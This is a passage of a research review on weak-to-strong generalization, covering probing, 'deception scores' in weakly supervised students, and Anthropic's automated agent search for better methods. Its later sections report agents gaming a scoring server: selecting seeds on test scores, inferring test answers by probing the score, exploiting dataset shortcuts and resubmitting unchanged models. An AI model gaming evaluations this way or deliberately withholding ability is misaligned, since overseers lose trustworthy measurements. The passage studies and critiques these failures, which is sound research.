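Human raters probably make both harmless and harmful errors. A rater who clicks the wrong button or loses concentration makes mistakes that a student can't predict, and these should average out. But people also share biases. Many raters may miss the same subtle bug in a program or prefer a confident answer to a correct one. A language model can represent features such as tone and difficulty, so it can learn errors that depend on them.

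The worry about imitation saliency is that pretraining on human writing may make this worse. In terms of the projection, human errors would then lie largely within what the student can represent.

Collecting more human labels mainly reduces the harmless errors. If five raters label each question and the developer takes the majority answer, most individual slips disappear but shared mistakes remain. Comparing the raters with one another doesn't expose the shared mistakes either. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal only how their errors differ from the average error, and that the error they all share can change which weighting is best for the student.

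None of these experiments measured how readily a strong model copies human mistakes. Ye and colleagues did use human supervisors, but their workers could still compare the answers fairly reliably. On the elicitation account, a strong student might also resist a human error when it knows the right answer well. Burns and colleagues proposed an experiment in which children in about the third grade supervise today's strongest models, to check whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Researchers could use questions with known answers to count how many of the children's mistakes the model repeats.

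## The student's pretraining and objectives

The case for weak-to-strong generalization depends on the assumptions that pretraining has already given the student the knowledge the task needs and that nothing else in its training conflicts with using that knowledge. Pretraining leakage casts doubt on the first assumption, since a student may have the knowledge only because people wrote the answers down. The second could fail if a developer trains the student for conflicting goals.

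### Students that had never seen a label

To avoid leakage, Burns and colleagues turned from text to images. Their supervisor was the image classifier AlexNet, and their students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so the students had never seen an example of a person assigning an image to a category. They also can't take questions as prompts, so prompting could not replace finetuning here.

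AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, about 40 for each of the 1,000 categories. The researchers froze each student and trained only a linear probe on its features to predict AlexNet's labels. The ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained on the correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on another 10,000 images.

| Student network | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
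| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

The standard error of each score is about half a point, so chance can't explain gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points. Xu and colleagues later got somewhat higher student accuracies with the same supervisor and architectures. The PGRs are less certain than the gains because the training set had only forty images per category, and a probe trained on more correct labels might have set a higher ceiling.

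This is good evidence that a student can beat its supervisor without having seen human answers to the task. It is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, because people can recognise and name ImageNet's categories, and the features that distinguish them are visible in the pictures. A simple probe might not bring out a skill that no person has.

The design also made AlexNet's mistakes hard to copy, because a linear probe on frozen features can't reproduce every error of a different network. According to the misfit argument, this favours a gain whenever the student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's. A student whose weights can all change can copy more of the supervisor's errors.

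### Right answers in the activations

Linear probes also show how much a language model represents beyond the answers it gives. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on correct labels, and its accuracy rose from 72% to 78% when they first finetuned the model on weak labels. This closed 60% of the gap to the 82% reached by full finetuning.

Earlier work on misleading patterns found that a model finetuned on biased labels can give very biased answers while its activations still separate right from wrong quite cleanly. This suggests finetuning on weak labels first, to make the concept easier to read from the activations, and then reading it with a simple probe. Training the probe still requires correct labels.

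The experiment shows that a wrong answer from a weakly supervised student is poor evidence that the student lacks the right one. Probing could therefore help distinguish a student that has lost its knowledge from one that still has it but answers differently. The experiment doesn't test leakage, because it used the same kind of public datasets whose content had probably appeared in pretraining.

### When the gain appears during pretraining

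*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026) examines how the student's knowledge builds up during pretraining. The researchers used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Models with about 1 billion parameters from the same families supplied weak labels for two preference tasks, harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers froze each checkpoint, trained a linear output layer for one pass over the weak labels, and repeated this with five random seeds.

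The earliest students, including those from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, failed to beat their supervisor. Accuracy then rose past the supervisor's and levelled off, with some fluctuation between checkpoints. The paper describes this as a phase transition. A 7-billion-parameter model that has barely begun pretraining may not yet be stronger than its supervisor. If so, it has no extra knowledge to elicit, which would also explain the early failures.

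The researchers also measured how accurately a linear probe could perform each task using the checkpoints' features. Probe accuracy predicted the student's accuracy better than pretraining loss did, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. But the student was itself a linear layer on the same frozen features, so the two accuracies should be closely related anyway.

The paper's theory explains why a good starting point could matter so much. It represents the student as a direction in a space with d dimensions, where the correct answer depends only on the input's component along one hidden direction. A student that starts in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the hidden one, with a correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For a class of difficult functions, training on a number of examples proportional to d cannot amplify a correlation this small, even if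 every label is correct.

The theory treats pretraining as finding the direction along which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the hidden one, finetuning begins in a region where

pull towards the truth ≥ μr² − φr

Here r is the student's distance from the truth, μ describes the curvature of the loss, and φ is the most that the weak labels can distort the average gradient. The right-hand side is positive when r is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 2 and φ = 0.2, for example, the inequality guarantees a pull towards the truth until the student is within 0.1 of it. Closer than that, the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull. This matches the levelling-off in the language models, at least qualitatively.

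In simulations, students with a good starting point quickly beat their supervisor, levelled off, and slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level if training went on too long. Those with a poor starting point never beat it. The theory guarantees success only for starting points very close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three example functions, although in simulations starting points up to about 50 degrees away could work.

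The paper argues only that pretraining is central for language models, and its proof does not show that pretraining is necessary in every setting. The paper cites four theoretical works in which a student beats its supervisor without pretraining, for instance because the student has more capacity.

The checkpoints also don't separate general ability from leakage. As pretraining continues, a model gets better at representing language in general and is trained on more of what people have written about harmful and helpful behaviour. Either could produce the gain. A cleaner test would pretrain two models on the same text, except with discussion of the task removed for one of them, and give both the same weak supervisor. Of the three experiments, the image one still comes closest to testing knowledge that is absent from human text.

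### A second goal that conflicts with the weak labels

Even a student with the right knowledge may not use it if another part of its training rewards something else. Developers usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals sometimes conflict. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the mathematics study, examined where the student's new mistakes occur when the goals conflict.

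Their weak supervisors taught harmlessness, using pairs of responses to the same prompt. One student trained only on the weak labels. Other students had a second objective as well, in one of two forms:

- In the explicit conflict, whenever the student ranked the harmful response higher, an extra loss term pushed it further in that direction.
- In the implicit conflict, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons about helpfulness with correct human labels.

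A new error is a test pair that the first student ranked correctly and the student with two objectives ranked wrongly. To decide which pairs a model "knows", Yang and colleagues trained a copy of it on correct labels and checked whether it gave the correct response a probability of at least 75%. They then defined

deception score = new errors on pairs the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all new errors

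If the second objective causes 200 new errors and 60 of them are on such pairs, the score is 0.3.

The first tests used reward models built from GPT-2 and OPT, both already old in 2024. All the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose as the student got stronger or the supervisor weaker. The same pattern appeared in language models trained directly on the supervisor's choices, without its probabilities, and in further runs with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the main version of this direct training, students of the two weakest supervisors did worse than those supervisors, so they showed no basic weak-to-strong gain either.

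Yang and colleagues count any positive score as deception, because they expect a well-behaved student to make no new errors in this area. But new errors scattered at random would also produce a positive score. If 40% of the pairs that the first student ranked correctly lie in the area, random new errors would give a score of about 0.4.

The researchers checked whether the area's growth could explain the rising scores. With GPT-2 XL as supervisor, the score rose faster than the area's share of all test pairs, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. But they should have compared the score with the area's share of the pairs that the first student ranked correctly, because only those pairs can become new errors, and the pairs a strong model knows are probably overrepresented among them.

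Ordinary training could also concentrate a student's errors where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has no representation of what the supervisor knows. Suppose the supervisor gives the better response a probability of 0.55 on one kind of pair and 0.90 on another. A student that fits these labels scores the better response higher by 0.2 on the first kind and by 2.2 on the second. If a second objective lowers both differences by 0.5, the student will prefer the worse response on the first kind of pair but still prefer the better one on the second.

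The same reasoning may apply to students that see only the supervisor's choices. A supervisor makes more mistakes on pairs it is unsure about, so the student gets contradictory examples for those pairs and learns a less secure ranking. This could also explain why one proposed remedy, keeping only correct and confident labels, did not lower the deception score. Filtering removes the bad labels on difficult pairs but leaves the student with hardly any training on them, so a second objective can still easily change its answers. Nobody has tested this explanation against the one Yang and colleagues prefer.

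The explicit-conflict design favours high scores because the extra loss applies only where the student is already wrong, which is most likely where it learned errors from the weak labels.

Bootstrapping, which placed an intermediate model between the supervisor and Mistral 7B, worked better as a remedy. It lowered the score and raised accuracy, but much of the problem remained. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so small differences between scores mean little. The finding that the score generally rises with the capability gap is more reliable, since it held across several model families, training methods and confidence thresholds.

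They also looked for deception without giving the student a second objective, by comparing students trained on weak labels with models trained on correct ones. The scores again rose with the student's ability, but they acknowledge that this result is ambiguous. A stronger student could answer correctly more of the questions that the supervisor labels wrongly, so copying those labels would produce the same pattern.

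Whatever the cause, the location of the errors matters because a supervisor who tests the student only on questions the supervisor can answer will underestimate how much a second objective has damaged it. The deception score understates this problem because it leaves out new errors on pairs that neither model knows, which the supervisor would also miss.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

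The tests so far used reward models and direct preference training. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct supervised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two public datasets of harmlessness comparisons, with 5,000 pairs each for training the weak model, training the strong model and testing.

The weak model trained on human preferences, either by supervised finetuning (SFT), which imitates the preferred responses, or by RLHF. It then relabelled the second set of pairs. The strong model either imitated the responses the weak model preferred or was trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a reward model trained on the weak labels supplies the reward. The two options for each model give four pipelines.

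The researchers converted the probabilities a finished model gives to two existing responses into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the human-preferred one is better. They didn't assess the responses that the models write. Their main measure, blind-spot deception, is the share of the strong model's errors on which it is confidently wrong and the weak model is unsure. At the main threshold, the strong model's confidence must be below 0.25 and the weak model's between 0.25 and 0.75. A broader measure also includes errors on which both models are confidently wrong.

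The table gives both measures, with accuracy in per cent calculated from the error counts in the paper.

| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model | Accuracy | Blind-spot score | Broader score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 50.1 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 49.7 | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | SFT | 50.0 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 53.2 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
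| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 50.2 | 0.023 | 0.138 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 44.0 | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | SFT | 50.0 | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 45.6 | 0.073 | 0.300 |

The low accuracies limit what the study can show. No strong model scored much above the 50% expected from guessing, and two scored clearly below it. Comparing response probabilities may be a poor measure of what the models can do, since a model can write safe responses without giving them a higher probability than unsafe ones. Because the models showed almost no ability on the test, the results may also not apply to students that have generalised successfully.

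On each dataset, the highest blind-spot score came from a model trained with RLAIF. But the worst pipeline differed between the datasets, and one RLAIF score was only 0.019, so reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce these errors. How the weak model was trained affects where it is unsure.

On HH-RLHF, which RLAIF pipeline is worse depends on which of the two measures is used. With the RLHF supervisor, 7.3% of the strong model's errors were confident mistakes where the supervisor was unsure, and another 22.7% were confident mistakes that the supervisor shared. With the SFT supervisor, the figures were 16.2% and 7.6%. Shared mistakes may well be more dangerous for human supervision, because people who are confidently wrong, unlike those who know they are unsure, have no reason to ask for help or spend longer on a question.

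Osooli and colleagues also looked for a warning sign and found that the blind-spot score rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence across repeated rounds of weak labelling. The rank correlation was 0.93 over the eight cases and 0.89 without the most extreme one. They call this exploratory because there are only eight cases and all the models come from one family. The link may also result partly from how the two quantities are measured, since a model whose confidence stays near 0.5 can't make confident errors. They have not tested whether reducing the variance, or choosing models by it, leads to fewer such errors.

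### Error patterns and intent

Both studies use "deception" to mean a count of errors in a certain place. Deception in the ordinary sense also requires that the model has the right answer and gives a wrong one to mislead, which neither measure establishes.

Yang and colleagues don't show that the student represents the right answer internally when it makes the error. They infer the strong model's knowledge from a separate copy trained on correct labels, but the student trained on weak labels may never have learned to apply that knowledge to the task. Probing the student's own activations would give more direct evidence. Even finding the right answer there would not prove intent, because the students that Burns and colleagues probed had no second goal, and their activations also contained information missing from their answers.

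To demonstrate intent, a study would have to show that the student's errors depend on the supervisor. Researchers could, for example, give the student the same question with different information about what the supervisor knows or will check. If the student answered correctly when told its answer would be checked and wrongly when told it wouldn't, ordinary uncertainty about the question could not explain the difference. Neither study ran such a test.

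None of these studies used a student that deliberately withholds its ability. The students made mistakes because of weak labels, a conflicting loss or limited knowledge, so their results can't show whether weak supervision would bring out an ability that a model was withholding. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because a student that gave exactly its supervisor's answers would fit the weak labels perfectly, and naive finetuning would not train it to do better.

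Researchers could test this by measuring a strong model's ability, training it to answer below that level, and then finetuning it on weak labels to see how much of the ability returns.

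## Automated search for better methods and a production trial

People designed the training methods described so far. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents searched for better ones and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on chat preferences, where tuned versions of earlier methods reached 0.23. That improvement is larger than the one Burns and colleagues got from the auxiliary confidence loss in 2023, and it is the largest anyone has claimed, excluding PGRs that are high only because the gap is tiny. Anthropic then tried one of the new methods on a production model, and it made no measurable difference.

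### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. They chose these models to get a wide performance gap, a supervisor that did better than guessing, and finetuning runs of under two hours. They built three binary classification tasks, each with an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test.

| Task | Question for the model | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
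|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which response is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Is the solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K problems | AIME 2024 and 2025 problems |
| Coding | Is the program correct? | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

The search used only the chat task. The researchers held back mathematics and coding because the agents kept finding ways to solve those two tasks without the weak supervisor or the student's own knowledge.

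To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about
- an unsupervised method based on the student's zero-shot answers
- reinforcement learning that teaches the student to write critiques for the supervisor

The best of these had a PGR of 0.23 across both kinds of test data, similar to the poor reward-modelling results of 2023.

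Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own sandbox, which contained no correct labels, and shared findings and code with the others. An agent could submit predictions to a remote server any number of times and get back a PGR for each set. After five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

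The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Even if both researchers had worked around the clock for seven days, their total would have been 336 hours, less than half the agents' total. The result is better evidence of what a large amount of cheap search can find than of how agents compare with people per hour of work.

It also mattered that each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, which would be a PGR just under 0.7.

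### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The method that reached 0.97 is not among them.

One of the five, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as a message sent over a noisy channel. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example and corrects the labels to match:

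1. The pretrained student compares each pair of responses under several prompts and in both orders. Each comparison gives a margin, which is the log probability of answering "A" minus that of answering "B". Three prompts and two orders give six margins.
2. The method records four features of the example: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they favour the same response as the weak label.
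3. It fits two rates that depend on these features. One is how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and the other is how often it picks A when B is better. There are no correct labels to fit, so the method chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. It combines the margins and the rates into a new probability for each label, and softens the uncertain ones.
5. The student trains on the new labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the rates and labels, and repeats this step once.

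Alternating in this way between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them is called expectation–maximisation (EM). Step 4 is Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better | margins)

Suppose the margins give A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor picks B on such examples 20% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better, the new probability for A is

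(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.40

and the new label favours B. If the supervisor is close to guessing, with rates of 45% and 55%, the probability for A is 0.66, and the new label still favours A.

The signal from the student is its preference between the two responses when prompted. The auxiliary confidence loss also mixes the student's answer with the weak label, but it gives that answer the same weight on every example in a batch. The EM method varies the weight according to how reliable the supervisor seems. Its estimate of that reliability depends on the student's margins, so biases shared by the two models can distort it. If both models prefer longer responses, their agreement will look like evidence that both are right.

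### Keeping the labels that fit the student's representation

Overlap-density selection, with a PGR of 0.75, does not use the student's answers at all. It uses the pretrained student's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which one of its layers represents each example. Examples that the student represents as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The method gives every training example four scores:

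- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the weak label from the embedding
- what share of the nearest examples have the same weak label
- how close those neighbours are
- how close the supervisor's confidence in its preferred answer is to 89%

At the 89% target, the entropy of the supervisor's prediction is half its maximum. The idea is that a supervisor more confident than this may be relying on a shortcut, and a less confident one may be guessing. The method puts the four scores on a common scale, takes their weighted sum, keeps the top-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two classes, and finetunes the student on those.

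This filter should remove many random mistakes, which usually differ from the labels around them. It is less likely to catch systematic mistakes that follow a feature in the student's embeddings, because those labels are easy to predict and match their neighbours. These mistakes also harm students the most, so such a large gain from this filter is a little surprising. Wen and colleagues call overlap density an "alien" idea, although in 2024 Shin and colleagues had proposed choosing data by its estimated overlap.

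Another of the five methods trains the student for two passes on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. This simple schedule had a PGR of 0.68. One of the human-tuned baselines also trained on confident labels, and it reached 0.23 at most. Returning to the full dataset may account for the whole difference, but some of it could come from better settings or lucky scores.

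The more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's hidden states that gives consistent answers when the two responses swap places. It resamples the training data according to whether that direction agrees with the weak labels, then adjusts the student to give answers that are confident and consistent under the swap. Finally, it combines the predictions of sixteen students trained this way. Combining sixteen models would probably also improve results with correct labels, so unless the ceiling also combines sixteen models, some of the PGR reflects a generally better training recipe.

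### From chat to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the methods to the tasks they had held back. They allowed themselves to retune settings but not to add or remove parts of either method.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Its coding result was about half its chat result but twice the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

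These are the most convincing results in the study, because a method that scored well only through chance features of the chat test would not be expected to do well on mathematics. But the tests used the same two Qwen models, so they can't show whether the methods work for other pairs. The retuning may also be a weakness. If PGR guided it, the settings for the new tasks were also chosen using the correct answers.

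### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production trial, the researchers applied the EM method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement says that this trial used the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder also calls it the best one. The research report identifies it as the EM method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 and carried over to mathematics and coding therefore seems not to have been tested in production.

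Wen and colleagues attribute this to the signal from the student, because the base model's margins between A and B on the production comparisons were too small to correct many labels. The method's arithmetic makes this plausible. In the earlier example, the margins gave A a 70% chance. If they had given it 50%, the new label would have given A a 22% chance when the reliable supervisor chose B, and 45% when the unreliable one did. Both new labels favour B, as the weak label did, so without an informative margin the method can make a label less certain but has little basis for reversing it.

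The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's preferences and that the method itself may be sound. They tried only one way of getting a margin, which required the model to answer with a single letter. They did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gives to longer continuations.

Some independent evidence supports this explanation. In 2025, internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, produced a useful reward model for the same Claude model. The Claude model's base model therefore seems to contain a good deal of information about which responses people prefer, although the two trials may not have used comparable data. Poor zero-shot answers also caused the second method to fail on coding. Both failures suggest that researchers should check the quality of the student's prompted answers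 before relying on methods built on them, and that requires at least a few correct labels.

### What repeated scoring adds

Because the agents had unlimited submissions, every test score could influence what they tried next. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, but that alone can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs because scores far above the true value are rare. If the measured PGRs of equally good runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten runs would average about 0.08 above the true value, and the best of 1,000 about 0.16 above.

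Repeated selection can do more than this when each round builds on the last. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each selection brings information from the correct answers into the training, even though the agent never sees those answers. Some agents also worked out the correct answers to a few test questions by changing their predictions and checking whether the score rose.

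A fresh test would reveal a model that had scored well only by luck. But if the scores led the search to a model that really is better, a fresh test will confirm the improvement, even though the improvement depended on correct answers that the imagined supervisor doesn't have.

Limiting the number of submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was very tight, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. With more practical limits, the agents used their submissions sparingly and still found the same hacks.

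Wen and colleagues also checked whether the methods became more complicated during the search, since a long list of added tricks can be a sign of overfitting to one dataset. Complexity rose at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring, but the check would not detect overfitting that comes from picking a lucky seed, because that doesn't make a method more complicated.

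### Shortcuts that pass out-of-distribution tests

A dataset can also contain patterns that give away the answers. On the mathematics task, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. The coding task contained programs written by several language models, and one agent grouped the programs by which model had probably written them, then used the fact that some groups contained more correct programs than others. Other agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them. These tricks all yield accurate labels without using the weak supervisor.

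High-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, which researchers normally expect to expose shortcuts. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. The out-of-distribution problems were different or harder, but the patterns were still there. The most common answer can be a good guess for competition problems as well as for the training problems, and running a program reveals its bugs however hard the problem is.

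On the chat task, the out-of-distribution data had another weakness as a check. The server calculated PGR on a test that included this data, so the agents were also selecting methods for their performance on it.

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified entries that used hacks such as picking the most common answer or running the code. But none of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the environment was patched, so some may have gone unnoticed. Disqualification also doesn't correct for ordinary selection, in which every submission is honest but the test is used to choose among them.

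Whether a signal counts as a shortcut also depends on what the experiment is meant to represent. Yang and colleagues chose mathematical solutions by how often the student arrived at the same answer, which was a legitimate part of their method. Wen and colleagues treated a similar signal as a hack because they wanted to know what could be learned from the weak supervisor and the student's latent abilities. A developer would want to use any signal that would still exist for superhuman work. Results from running a program against tests might still be available, at least for some code, but differences between the particular models that wrote a benchmark's programs would not.

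### Later searches and the missing replication

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

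The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. When agents searched against a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. This is a good reason to distrust any single score from a search, including the 0.97. The August study doesn't retest that number, because it has no weak supervisor. Two of its three authors also worked on the earlier study.

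Selection remained a problem with the new design. Chen and colleagues note that their headline comparison with human ideas uses the best of roughly 150 scored methods and is therefore "biased upwards". Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and one of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard.

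The August study also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for a production-grade model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent searched on the large model directly, whereas the April trial used a method found on small models. The April researchers had warned that methods found at one scale might not suit another. The agent was optimising the same audit score that the study reports, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

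*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports similar results from an unrelated project, in which agents wrote software to detect and divide up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One agent consistently favoured general solutions, even when they scored lower, while another optimised the score as far as it could and memorised the rows used for scoring. The programs from all twelve runs still beat an empty starting program on held-out data. The winning program did about ten times better on that data than the existing production system and replaced it. Automated search can therefore improve production systems, provided someone checks the results on data the search never used.

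*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the April experiment to illustrate an early stage of automation, in which people choose the metric and agents optimise it. People still have to judge whether a higher PGR reflects progress on the underlying problem or only on the metric. The paper predicts that this will get harder once agents also design the metrics, because a flaw in a metric would spread to all the research that optimises it.

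Anthropic has released the code and data, so other groups could repeat the chat experiment, but no independent replication of the 0.97 result appears to have been published by early October 2026. The most informative replication would fix the best method and all its settings in advance, then run it once on a new pair of models and a preference dataset that was not used in the search.
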